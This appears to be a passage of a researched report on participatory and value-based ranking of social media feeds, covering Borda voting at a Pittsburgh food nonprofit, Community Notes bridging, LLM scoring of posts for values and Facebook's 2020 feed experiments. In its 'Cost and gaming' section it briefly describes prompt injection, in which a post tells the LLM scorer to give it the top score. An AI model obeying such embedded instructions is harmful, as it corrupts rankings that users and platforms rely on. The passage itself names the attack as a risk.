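|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions in interviews or forums | Whether to act on them |
| Co-design | Help define goals and metrics | Whether to use the metrics, and with what weight |
| Voting on the rule | Set the trade-offs that the system applies | Who votes, on what, and with how many votes each |
| Continuous rating | Judge individual items, with direct effect | The question, and the formula that combines the ratings |

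Continuous rating gives people control over individual results for as long as they keep rating, but unlike a vote on the rule, it doesn't let them change how the system works.

### What musicians asked for

For *What is fair?* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer interviewed nine musicians, most from Spain and Uruguay, about streaming services. All nine wanted the services to promote women's music until listening was balanced, and they raised this in answer to a question that didn't mention gender. All nine also wanted recommendations to include less popular music.

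Some of their complaints would be hard to find in listening data. Two musicians disliked having ten-year-old songs at the top of their profiles, where the service had put them because they had the most plays. One of them also said that an automatic "radio" playlist mixed his band's songs with those of bands whose ideology he rejected. Most of the musicians wanted to choose which of their tracks the service promotes or, failing that, wanted it to favor their latest release.

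The musicians also said that a service should not try to change people's taste in music, which is hard to reconcile with promoting women until listening is balanced. One of them argued that whether somebody likes a song depends far more on its style than on the artist's gender, so a service could balance the genders without pushing listeners toward styles they dislike.

They disagreed on other points. Three thought artists with more songs should get more recommendations, four thought they shouldn't, and two were undecided. Everybody cared about local music, but only three clearly favored quotas for it. One suggested defining "local" by distance from the listener, because music near Uruguay's border with Brazil is more Brazilian than Uruguayan. Another wanted quotas in large countries for music from small ones. A company that promised to "support local artists" could choose any of these policies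 and still disappoint some of the people who wanted that support.

Ferraro and colleagues don't claim that the nine musicians in their study represent all musicians. The study was the weakest form of consultation, because the musicians were talking to researchers who had no control over any streaming service.

### From complaints to metrics

For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with content creators and dating app users, whose posts or profiles a recommender shows to other people. Participants described how platforms had treated them unfairly, then worked with the researchers to turn those experiences into fairness goals, definitions and metrics.

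*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) proposes one possible metric for creators, a score for how well a music service introduces an artist's songs to potential new fans. A low score would matter little to an established star, but it would show a new artist that the recommender isn't helping. The service could also compare scores across groups of artists to see whether some find it harder to build an audience.

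A company would still have to adopt such a metric, and its engineers may not know how to use it. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports interviews with people who work on recommenders at large technology companies. The interviewees struggled to define fairness, and half had trouble reusing fairness metrics their own companies already had.

### Fairness at a lending site

Kiva, a nonprofit, changed its recommender system. People use its website to lend small sums, such as $25, to borrowers around the world, and the recommender helps determine which requests lenders see.

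For *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023), Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees and found four ideas of fairness. One is to get the best results overall, by funding loans that do a lot of good or loans that borrowers are likely to repay. Another is to give everyone an equal chance of a loan. The third is to let lenders judge who deserves their money. The fourth is to fulfill the organization's duties, though the employees disagreed about what those duties were.

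These ideas conflict in practice. The loans that do the most good are often risky, and lenders who lose money have less to lend to the next borrower. Equal opportunity also means different things worldwide and on Kiva. Women around the world have less access to finance than men, which is a reason to promote their requests, and about 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to women. But lenders on Kiva already fund women's requests more readily than men's, so equal opportunity within the site would mean promoting men's requests. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) criticizes nearly all research on fair recommenders for avoiding such conflicts by applying a single definition of fairness to a single protected group.

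*A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment for which Kiva's staff had already chosen one definition of fairness. A loan request usually stays on the site for up to 30 days. Lenders fully fund most requests within four days, but they lose interest in the others until shortly before the deadline. The staff wanted to even out these waiting times.

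Every day, the new system predicted how likely each request was to remain short of its target that day. It drew 100 requests at random, favoring those more likely to fall short, and showed the 20 of these most likely to do so in a row labeled "Spotlighted by Kiva". In a 20-day test, this row replaced a popular row of loans to groups. Logged-in users added loans from the new row to their baskets 38% more often than the comparison group did from the old one, and other visitors did so 126% more often. Use of the other rows did not change significantly.

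This is encouraging, because companies often assume that fairness will reduce engagement. But people may put a loan in their basket without funding it, and visitors to a charity's website may be unusually willing to help those whom others have passed over. The borrowers also had no part in choosing the goal. Kiva's employees chose equal waiting time, and they could act on it because they ran the website.

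### Company forums and user juries

Meta has consulted users on a larger scale. In 2022 it paid the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, to bring together about 250 Facebook users in five countries to discuss misleading posts about climate change. That December it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on an online forum about bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups, asked experts questions, and answered a survey before and after.

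These forums included a much wider range of people than the interviews with musicians or Kiva's staff. But Meta chose the topics and could ignore the conclusions.

Facebook had earlier let users vote on changes to its terms, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part, a turnout they had no realistic chance of reaching. In December 2012, about 668,000 people voted, and 88% opposed changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had more than a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company adopted the changes.

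A user jury is a smaller group that decides particular cases. In *Digital Juries* (2020), Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang tested juries for content moderation, using one design in which jurors voted separately and another in which they discussed the case before voting. The jurors considered juries fairer than platforms' usual process, but disagreed about whether the verdicts should be binding or advisory.

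In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues replaced human jurors with predictions. Their system learns how individual people label toxic comments. A designer specifies who should be on the jury, for example how many women, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. When content moderators chose the juries, 14% of the labels changed. Predicting votes makes it practical to use a jury on every comment, but the designer still picks the jury, and the people whose views the system imitates have no say in how those views are used.

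### Letting people's models vote

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, also used models to stand in for people, but participants built their own models and decided whether the models represented them. Stray and colleagues used this project as their example of participation. The project helped 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, decide where to send surplus food from shops and canteens. The nonprofit's dispatchers were making these decisions by hand, sometimes more than 100 a day, and a fifth of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations.

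The dispatchers faced a trade-off. Sending food to the nearest food pantry saves volunteers driving time, but the donors are often in wealthy areas, so the food may not reach the people who need it most. Over the course of a year, the researchers worked with three employees, eight recipient organizations, six donors and six volunteers (one of them a couple) in the following steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate where the recipients live, and the number of weeks since an organization's last donation.
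2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organizations should get a donation.
3. A computer estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. It assumed that people usually choose the organization with the higher weighted sum, and that their choices are less predictable when the sums are close.
4. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, compared the two models, and chose the one that represented them better.
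5. For each donation, every model ranked all the eligible organizations, and a Borda count combined the rankings.
6. A dispatcher saw the top 12, with an explanation of how each group had ranked them, and made the final choice.

The third step produces a formula much like a platform's scoring formula, except that the weights come from one person's judgments about who should get the food.

Of the 15 people who completed every session, 10 chose the model that a computer had learned from their answers to questions, and five chose their own rules. One employee's rules stressed poverty and income, but her answers stressed travel time because the questions reminded her of daily work. She chose the learned model. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules, even though they matched only 76% of his later answers, compared with 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy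 should follow principles. So even when people build the objective themselves, it depends on how they are asked.

### A Borda count, worked through

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) lists it among the traditions behind participatory design. One social choice method is the Borda count, in which voters rank the options. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. With *m* options, the option ranked *k*th gets *m* − *k* points.

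The participants in Pittsburgh also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one wanted unequal weights, and their average gave the nonprofit's staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The preferences in this example are invented, and everyone in a group has the same ones.

| Group (votes) | Ranking | Nearby pantry | After-school program | Shelter |
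|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | Pantry, program, shelter | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients (24) | Shelter, program, pantry | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers (19) | Program, pantry, shelter | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors (11) | Shelter, program, pantry | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | | 111 | 119 | 70 |

Although the after-school program has the fewest first-choice votes, it wins because nobody ranks it last. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win with 46 votes. So the Borda count tends to favor compromises.

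### What happened to the food

Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organizations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the recipients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
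| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas without increasing the distance. Choosing organizations at random would have given a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm achieved most of the possible reduction in inequality.

These results are simulated, and a real volunteer or food pantry might have turned down some of the matches. They also don't show that participation caused the improvement, because *WeBuildAI* compares the algorithm with dispatchers and with chance, but not with a simple formula written by an expert. The dispatchers tended to choose organizations they had used recently because those were the ones they remembered, and almost any consistent formula would have avoided that.

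The case for participation therefore rests more on what people thought of the process. In interviews, all the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the nonprofit seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight also felt more sympathy for the nonprofit, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. But one volunteer trusted the staff less after seeing that they gave little weight to poverty. The interviewees had stayed with the project and were talking to the researchers who ran it, so a random sample of stakeholders might have been less enthusiastic.

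Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next. Later research has reused their data and method. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reports simulations with the models of 18 stakeholders, and *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems built from many people's models.

### Can voters cheat?

A voter can sometimes gain from a Borda count by lying. Suppose one of the three employees, who controls about 15.3 votes, pretends to like the after-school program least. The program drops to 103.7 points, the shelter rises to 85.3, and the employee's favorite, the pantry, wins with 111. But if all three do the same, the program drops to 73 and the shelter, their least favorite, wins with 116.

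Lee and colleagues considered cheating almost impossible in their system because one model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. This reasoning is convincing for someone trying to influence a single donation, but less so for an organization with a lasting interest. For example, the manager of a small pantry could answer every question in favor of small organizations and gain a little each time.

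People can manipulate a ranking based on behavior, just as they can vote strategically. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies how fans could promote a little-known artist by coordinating changes to their playlists, which a streaming service uses as training data. Strategic voting is therefore a reason to design the vote carefully, but not a reason to rank by clicks instead.

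### Approval from both sides

Adding up votes can also let the larger side of a divided community win every time. Bridging avoids this problem by favoring items that people from opposing groups approve of. Suppose 90% of one side and 10% of the other approve of the angry political post in the three-post example, while 60% of each side approve of the how-to guide. If the first side has three times as many members, the political post has 70% approval overall and wins a simple vote, but a bridging system would choose the guide.

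The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't ask the raters about their politics. It infers their positions from the ratings, using a model that it has published:

rating = baseline + rater effect + note effect + (rater position × note position)

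The baseline is the same for every rating. The rater effect is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The product at the end is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of a scale and negative if they are on opposite sides. On American topics, the scale roughly matches the political left and right. The note effect is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generous raters and shared views.

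In the example below, the figures are invented, the rater effects are zero, and raters have a position of either +1 or −1.

| | One-sided note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 and at −1 | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Note effect | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Note position | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rating from people at +1 | 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.35 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.8 |
| Rating from people at −1 | 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.35 + 0.45 − 0 = 0.8 |
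| Average rating | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The one-sided note has the higher average because most of its raters share its point of view. X uses the note effect instead of the average. Its basic rule is to show notes with an effect of at least 0.40, subject to further checks, so only the bridging note appears.

The computer estimates all the effects and positions together by searching for the values that best reproduce the ratings. X adds a penalty for large values, five times as heavy for effects as for positions. The model therefore explains approval by shared views where possible, and a note gets a high effect only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

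X's Community Notes shows a note only if raters from different sides find it helpful, which makes it hard for one political camp to take over the system, however many members it has. A group that wanted to cheat would need accounts whose past ratings put them on different sides. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and X won't show an accurate correction if one side refuses to accept it. Most proposed notes never appear. The system also places raters on a single scale, which gives no special protection to a minority that both sides dislike.

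Raters control which notes appear under posts, and X's staff don't have to approve them, but X wrote the formula and can change it. The system also doesn't order the feed. Ordering the feed this way would require ratings from both sides on a huge number of posts, which is one reason some researchers train classifiers to recognize bridging posts from their text.

### Who takes part, and what can they change?

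The people with the most at stake are often the hardest to include. In Pittsburgh, nobody who ate the donated food helped build the algorithm. The nonprofit had no contact details for these people, and Lee and colleagues thought the recipients knew too little about how the food reached them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attributed to relying on volunteers. Recruiting people at random and paying them, as a citizens' assembly does, would help, but it would still miss people the organizers cannot contact.

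Having few participants is less of a problem for this method than it may seem, because the models they build can vote on thousands of decisions. Complexity is a greater obstacle, since the participants considered only eight factors and a large platform uses thousands of signals. The algorithm also took about five seconds per donation, far too long for a feed. A company could avoid both problems by asking people to vote in advance on a few weights, such as how much to favor new artists, and leaving the predictions to its engineers.

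Lee and colleagues also didn't know whether a vote would be enough in a polarized community or whether people would first have to talk to each other. The groups in Pittsburgh disagreed mostly about degree, since all of them put distance among their top three factors and wanted to help those in greater need.

The most serious objection to participation is that participants may only get to choose between options that somebody else has set. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes this argument about algorithms that assign students to schools, and concludes that collecting individual preferences may even hold back social justice. Parents can rank the schools, but ranking them doesn't improve the bad ones. Similarly, a music streaming service could let artists vote on how often to recommend newcomers and still never ask them about royalties, which one musician in *What is fair?* called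 "absurd".

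## How do language models rank posts by stated values?

Once values are chosen, a company has to work out which posts express them. The older method needed new labeled examples and a separate classifier for each concept. Large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 follow written instructions, so researchers can describe a value in a few sentences and ask the model how strongly a post expresses it.

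Social scientists have already written many of these descriptions. They define concepts carefully so that different researchers measure the same thing, and their definitions are often precise enough for a language model to apply. An essay from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, argues that ranking algorithms can now optimize directly for societal values. Earlier attempts did this less directly, for example by balancing liberal and conservative posts.

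### From a definition to a ranking

The method has four steps:

1. Take a definition or questionnaire that social scientists have tested, and rewrite it as instructions for judging a post.
2. Have a language model score each post on each value.
3. Compare a sample of the scores with labels from people.
4. Multiply each score by a weight, add up the results, and sort the posts by the total.

Suppose a user wants more posts that express caring and fewer that offer excitement, which psychologists call stimulation. The user gives caring a weight of 1 and stimulation a weight of −0.5. A language model scores the three posts from the earlier example on a scale from 0 to 6 (the scores are invented).

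| Post | Caring | Stimulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an angry political post | 0 | 5 | 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 |
| B: a how-to guide | 2 | 1 | 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| C: a friend's photo | 5 | 1 | 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 |

The order is C, B, A, so the political post drops from first to last. This ranking ignores engagement, so a company would probably add the new total to its existing formula. With a weight of 0.1 on the total, the combined scores for A, B and C would be 0.55, 0.45 and 0.95, and the political post would come second.

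Reordering a feed can change what people read even if no post is removed. In an experiment with 585 people, Chan and colleagues found that moving a Reddit post from the top of a feed to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of people choosing to read it by about 40%. Few participants thought that position had influenced them.

Developers can also use ready-made scores. Jigsaw, a Google unit, runs the Perspective API, which other companies and researchers use to detect toxic comments. Jigsaw has added experimental "bridging" attributes to it, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to rank posts with them. The first sorts posts by the average of the bridging attributes, and the second subtracts from that the average of negative attributes, such as insults and moral outrage. Jigsaw partly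 funded the tests of both.

The Perspective API predicts from the text alone whether a post has qualities that might bring people together. Unlike Community Notes, it doesn't wait for ratings, so it can score a new post immediately. However, the score doesn't reflect approval from people on either side.

### Scoring posts for anti-democratic attitudes

The first well-known demonstration came from Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. A "societal objective function" is their term for a ranking objective built from an established social science measure. They chose a measure of anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists had used in a study of more than 32,000 people. It has eight parts:

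- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other side
- biased judgment of politicized facts

The original measure describes people, so the researchers had to adapt it to posts by asking how much a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two of them rated 405 political Facebook posts on each of the eight attitudes, from 1 (no sign) to 3 (a strong presence), for a total of 8 to 24 per post. For dislike of the other party, a post scored 2 if it contained either partisan name-calling or emotional exaggeration, and 3 if it contained both.

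They first tested the idea without a language model. In March 2023 they assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups read different versions of a mock feed of 60 political posts, and the seventh read nothing. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt toward each party, from 0 to 100. The table shows how cold people felt toward the other party, compared with those whose feed ranked posts by engagement.

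| What people saw | Coldness toward the other party |
|---|---|
| No feed | −0.40 SD |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −0.25 SD |
| Newest posts first | −0.23 SD |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with others | −0.20 SD |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −0.18 SD (not significant) |
| A balance of liberal and conservative posts | −0.06 SD (not significant) |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom made people about five points warmer toward the other party than the engagement feed did, without reducing their satisfaction or the time they spent reading. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices. A chronological feed increased warmth just as much, and people who read no feed felt warmest of all. The new ranking therefore seems to have avoided some of the harm of engagement ranking, with no sign that the posts it favored improved anyone's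 feelings. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it did not beat the chronological feed, but argue that companies may still prefer it because it leaves them in control of the order.

The researchers then turned their rating rules into prompts for GPT-4 and tested it on 200 posts that they had not used to refine the prompts. GPT-4's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.75. However, agreement varied greatly between the eight parts, and was no better than chance on support for undemocratic practices.

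Jia and colleagues blame the rarity of such posts, since the human raters gave 99% of all posts the lowest score. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they told GPT-4 to give a post a 2 for undemocratic practices if it contained name-calling or exaggeration, even if it showed no support for such practices. The total can therefore reflect how hostile a post sounds rather than whether it threatens democracy.

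In June 2023 they repeated the experiment with 558 new participants. People whose feed used GPT-4's scores felt 0.25 SD less cold toward the other party than those with the engagement feed, an effect nearly as large as the 0.27 SD from the feed based on human ratings. But these feeds contained only political posts, which make up about 2% of posts on Facebook, and people answered the questions immediately after reading.

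### Building classifiers for 78 values

Jia and colleagues spent considerable effort on one concept, but Kolluri and colleagues needed classifiers for all 78 values in their Alexandria library, so they used a simpler procedure. They kept each source's definition except for details that tied it to one platform. For example, the Chinese study's definition of "caring for others" referred to posts by tourism organizations. Kolluri and colleagues shortened it to users expressing concern for things such as other people's health and happiness.

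When somebody opens X with the Alexandria extension installed, the extension collects about 70 posts from the feed. It sends each one to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model, with definitions of the values the user has chosen. The model examines the text and any images and scores each value 0 if it is absent or unclear, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. This takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to supply posts.

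To check the scores, Kolluri and colleagues picked two values from each of their six source lists and 30 posts for each value. Five people rated every post. The model agreed with their average rating on whether the value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 69% for "restraint" to 100% for "biological and physiological needs". Its average error was 0.45 points on the three-level scale, while a single person's rating differed from the average of the other four by 0.61.

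The test was easier than real use because the researchers had removed posts that an outsider could not understand without more context. A model can be closer to the average judgment than most individuals are because people really do see posts differently. Someone with an unusual idea of restraint will still get a feed based on the average idea.

### Can people recognize the feed they asked for?

A feed may not reflect a user's choices even if each post is scored accurately. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. They gave GPT-4o definitions of the values and two posts they had scored by hand, then had it score each new post from 0 to 6 on every value. On about 4,500 posts labeled by at least four people, GPT-4o's average error was 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single person.

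In the first experiment, 141 X users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected posts from their own feeds, then filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, the researchers made two 20-post feeds from roughly 270 posts. One contained the posts that scored highest on a value the participant considered important, and the other contained the posts that X had ranked highest. The participant saw both feeds without labels and said which contained more content reflecting the value.

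People chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some values were much easier to recognize than others. For caring, they were right about 90% of the time, but for not upsetting others, only 47%.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders from −1 to 1. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of people who recognized their feed, assuming that everyone who couldn't tell the two feeds apart guessed at random. This share is twice the share of correct answers, minus 100%.

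| How the feed was ranked | Correct answers | Recognized without guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One important value, from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One value, set with a slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| Two or more values, set with sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

When people combined values, they probably recognized the result less than a quarter of the time. Most of the decline came with the second value, and adding more made little difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people struggled to keep several values in mind at once. The weighted sum may also contribute, because a post that weakly expresses four chosen values can outrank one that strongly expresses a single value.

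A smaller follow-up with 69 people compared the value-ranked feed with a random shuffle of the same posts instead of X's own ranking. The decline almost disappeared, with people who could move one slider right 71.1% of the time and those who could move all 19 right 69.4% of the time. Another possible explanation for the decline is that X's ranking already contained some of what people had asked for, which made it harder to tell apart from the value-ranked feed.

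The researchers also measured how much the new rankings differed from X's in 188 feeds from the 47 people who could adjust every slider. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on the share of post pairs that both rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06, which means the rankings agreed on 53% of pairs.

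The evidence does not fully support Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms "do not reflect the values that users want to see in their feeds". The near-zero tau shows that the new order was different, not that people preferred it, since a random shuffle would also have a tau near zero. Participants said which feed matched their settings, but the researchers did not test which one they would choose to read over several weeks. X had also selected all the posts beforehand, so tau would not reflect any agreement about which posts to leave out of the feed.

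### Readers disagree about what a post expresses

People often see different values in the same post. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve people labeled 1,000 Russian texts, with two people choosing the main value of each text from a list of ten. Even with definitions and examples to refer to, the two picked the same value only 62.4% of the time. *Whose Values?* (2025), for which 1,079 people labeled 5,211 social media posts, addresses this disagreement with models that predict which values a particular person will see in a post.

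Sarcasm and missing context make the problem worse. "What a caring government we have", written above a story about benefit cuts, might get a high score for caring. A reader may recognize the sarcasm from the author's name, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave their model only the text, images and links. An average error rate doesn't show how often a model fails on posts like this.

The labels may also be culturally biased. Earlier research has found that popular language models tend to reflect Western values, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say their scores may do the same. They add that this is hard to detect because there is no objectively correct label to compare the scores with. Agreement with human raters doesn't rule out bias if the raters share it, and all the people who checked Alexandria's scores lived in the United States. Jia and colleagues give the example of a model that misunderstands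 how a community writes and so fails to recognize that community's anti-democratic posts.

All three reranking studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer models probably handle sarcasm better, but readers will still disagree with one another however much the models improve.

### A post can express a value without serving it

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' prompt includes two hand-scored examples, one of which is a post from a war zone about people shot while carrying white flags. They gave it 6 out of 6 for caring, which is reasonable because its author is risking death to report what is happening to others. But someone who turned up the caring slider hoping for a kinder, calmer feed would get footage of killings.

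People seem to notice this difference. In interviews with 13 other users, one said they cared about nature but turned that slider down because they expected discussions of it on X to go badly. Another turned up achievement to get more posts about AI.

Another problem is that the scale gives a post 0 for a value whether the post contradicts the value or has nothing to do with it. In the three-post example, the angry political post scores 0 for caring even if it mocks people who need help, and so would a weather forecast. Only the negative weight on stimulation would place the post below the forecast. A user who raises tolerance will see more tolerant posts, but this won't place a bigoted post below a neutral one. A scale from −6 to 6 would fix this by allowing negative scores for posts that contradict a value.

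The opposite mistake is to penalize a post that does some good. Jia and colleagues point out that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and that protest is part of democratic politics. A formula that penalizes hostile language could bury a justified complaint. They recommend balancing several values instead of pursuing one, but the difficulty is then deciding how much weight to give each.

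### Cost and gaming

Scoring posts for a value such as caring costs less than it might seem, because a company needs to score each post only once. The score is a quality metric, the same for every viewer, whereas the chance of a click depends on the viewer, so a company has to predict it separately for every user and post. If users published 500 million posts a day and scoring each one cost a hundredth of a cent (both figures are invented), the bill would be $50,000 a day. Jia and colleagues suggest reducing the cost further by using a large model's scores to train a smaller one. Personalized scores like those *Whose Values?* proposes would lose much of the saving from scoring each post once, because the same post would need different scores for different readers.

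Gaming could be harder to deal with. Once caring posts rise in the feed, advertisers have a reason to add a caring sentence to their advertisements. Anyone who knows the prompt can test drafts on the same model until one scores well, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have published their prompt. Jia and colleagues also warn about prompt injection, in which a post contains instructions to the model, such as an order to give the post the highest score. None of the three studies could measure how much gaming would occur, because the people who wrote the posts didn't know their posts would be ranked this way.

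### Could a company or government impose its values?

The method works equally well for any value and any weight. A government that controlled a platform could change every user's feed without deleting any posts, by giving obedience to rules and tradition a weight of 1 and independent thought a weight of −1. It would not need to train a classifier for each forbidden idea, because a written description would be enough.

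Jia and colleagues accept that their method does not determine which values a system promotes or who chooses them, and that "bad actors" could exploit it. They reply that feeds already promote certain values, usually unstated, and that stating them openly would let people measure them and notice attempts to manipulate them. They also advise companies to try a new ranking on a small group first and to keep consulting ethicists, policymakers and the communities affected, especially marginalized ones. These precautions are sensible for a well-meaning company, but outsiders can check the weights only if the company publishes them, and a government that wants to spread propaganda will not consult its critics.

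Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the risk that platforms or governments could force values on people, and say they will discuss how to reduce it. But most of the safeguards they describe are meant to keep users from shutting out every value they dislike. One is to limit how far each person's settings can move a value from its usual level in the population. Another is to include some posts that go against a user's values but that many kinds of people appreciate. Their main protection against imposed values is to let users control the sliders and change them whenever they like.

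User control would help, but the company would still decide which sliders exist, where they start, and which posts are available to rank. Alexandria can only reorder posts X has already selected, and its developers note that the five values it shows first may influence what people choose. They imagine a "marketplace of values" to which anyone could contribute, but don't specify who would approve contributions or by what rules.

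The danger is more serious because people may object less to reranking than to warnings. In Jia and colleagues' first experiment, people whose feed blurred some posts behind warnings felt much more strongly than the engagement group that the platform threatened free speech, by 0.72 SD. People whose feed moved the same kinds of posts to the bottom saw no more of a threat than the engagement group did. This is probably because readers could see the warnings but couldn't tell that posts had moved. A government that wanted to avoid complaints would therefore do better to rerank posts than to label them.

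## What did the first experiments on live feeds find?

Jia and colleagues made people warmer toward the other party by moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom of a mock feed. But their participants read only political posts and answered questions immediately afterwards. To find out whether reranking matters in ordinary use, researchers have to change the feeds people already read, for days or months, and compare those people with a randomly chosen group whose feeds stay the same.

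### Two ways to change a real feed

Companies change their own rankings for some users all the time, but seldom with outside researchers. When academics do take part, they can ask for changes, but the company's staff have to make them, as Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026).

Researchers can also run experiments without the company's cooperation, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. When a volunteer opens the feed, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, where a classifier scores them. The extension then displays the posts in a new order based on the scores. In an experiment on X, this added about three seconds when the feed first loaded.

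| | Company changes its own ranking | Extension reorders the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | People use the normal app on any device | People use their real feed, but in a desktop browser |
| Independence | The company has to agree to each test | Researchers need no permission, but a redesign of the site can break the extension |
| Reach | Tens of thousands of people or more | Usually hundreds or thousands of volunteers |
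| Posts available | Everything on the platform | Mainly posts the company has already selected |
| Blind spot | The company may change the ranking during the test | Researchers can't alter what people see in the phone app |

### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let academics test changes to Facebook and Instagram on users who had agreed to take part. The academics registered their plans before they had any data, took no money from Meta, and had the final say on the analysis and the text. Meta could not block publication, though its researchers were part of the team. The experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December.

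In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), people with a chronological Facebook feed saw more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content. They also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

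Another experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of its about 23,000 Facebook users. Guess told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) that features like resharing substantially shape what people see, but that there was limited evidence of any effect on their politics.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a third experiment, with 23,377 users. Facebook estimated each user's politics and, for half of them, demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share those politics, including posts that weren't about politics. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed.

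| Source of the posts people saw | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side. The time people spent on Facebook did not change significantly. People with the altered feed saw fewer like-minded posts, but were more likely to react to, comment on or share each one they saw.

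None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect a change of about 0.02 standard deviations. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views, and found none significant.

The researchers suggest several reasons why attitudes did not change. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, people also get information from television and friends, and opinions are hard to shift during a heated campaign. Increasing like-minded posts might also do more harm than reducing them does good, but the researchers did not test an increase for ethical reasons. Stroud and Tucker, who led the project, said in CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They said three months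 may have been too short, or the platforms may have already been around for too long.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking in response to false claims of voter fraud. The changes pushed down news from untrustworthy sources after the election, and so altered the normal feed used as the comparison in the chronological-feed experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized Guess and colleagues for not reporting this.

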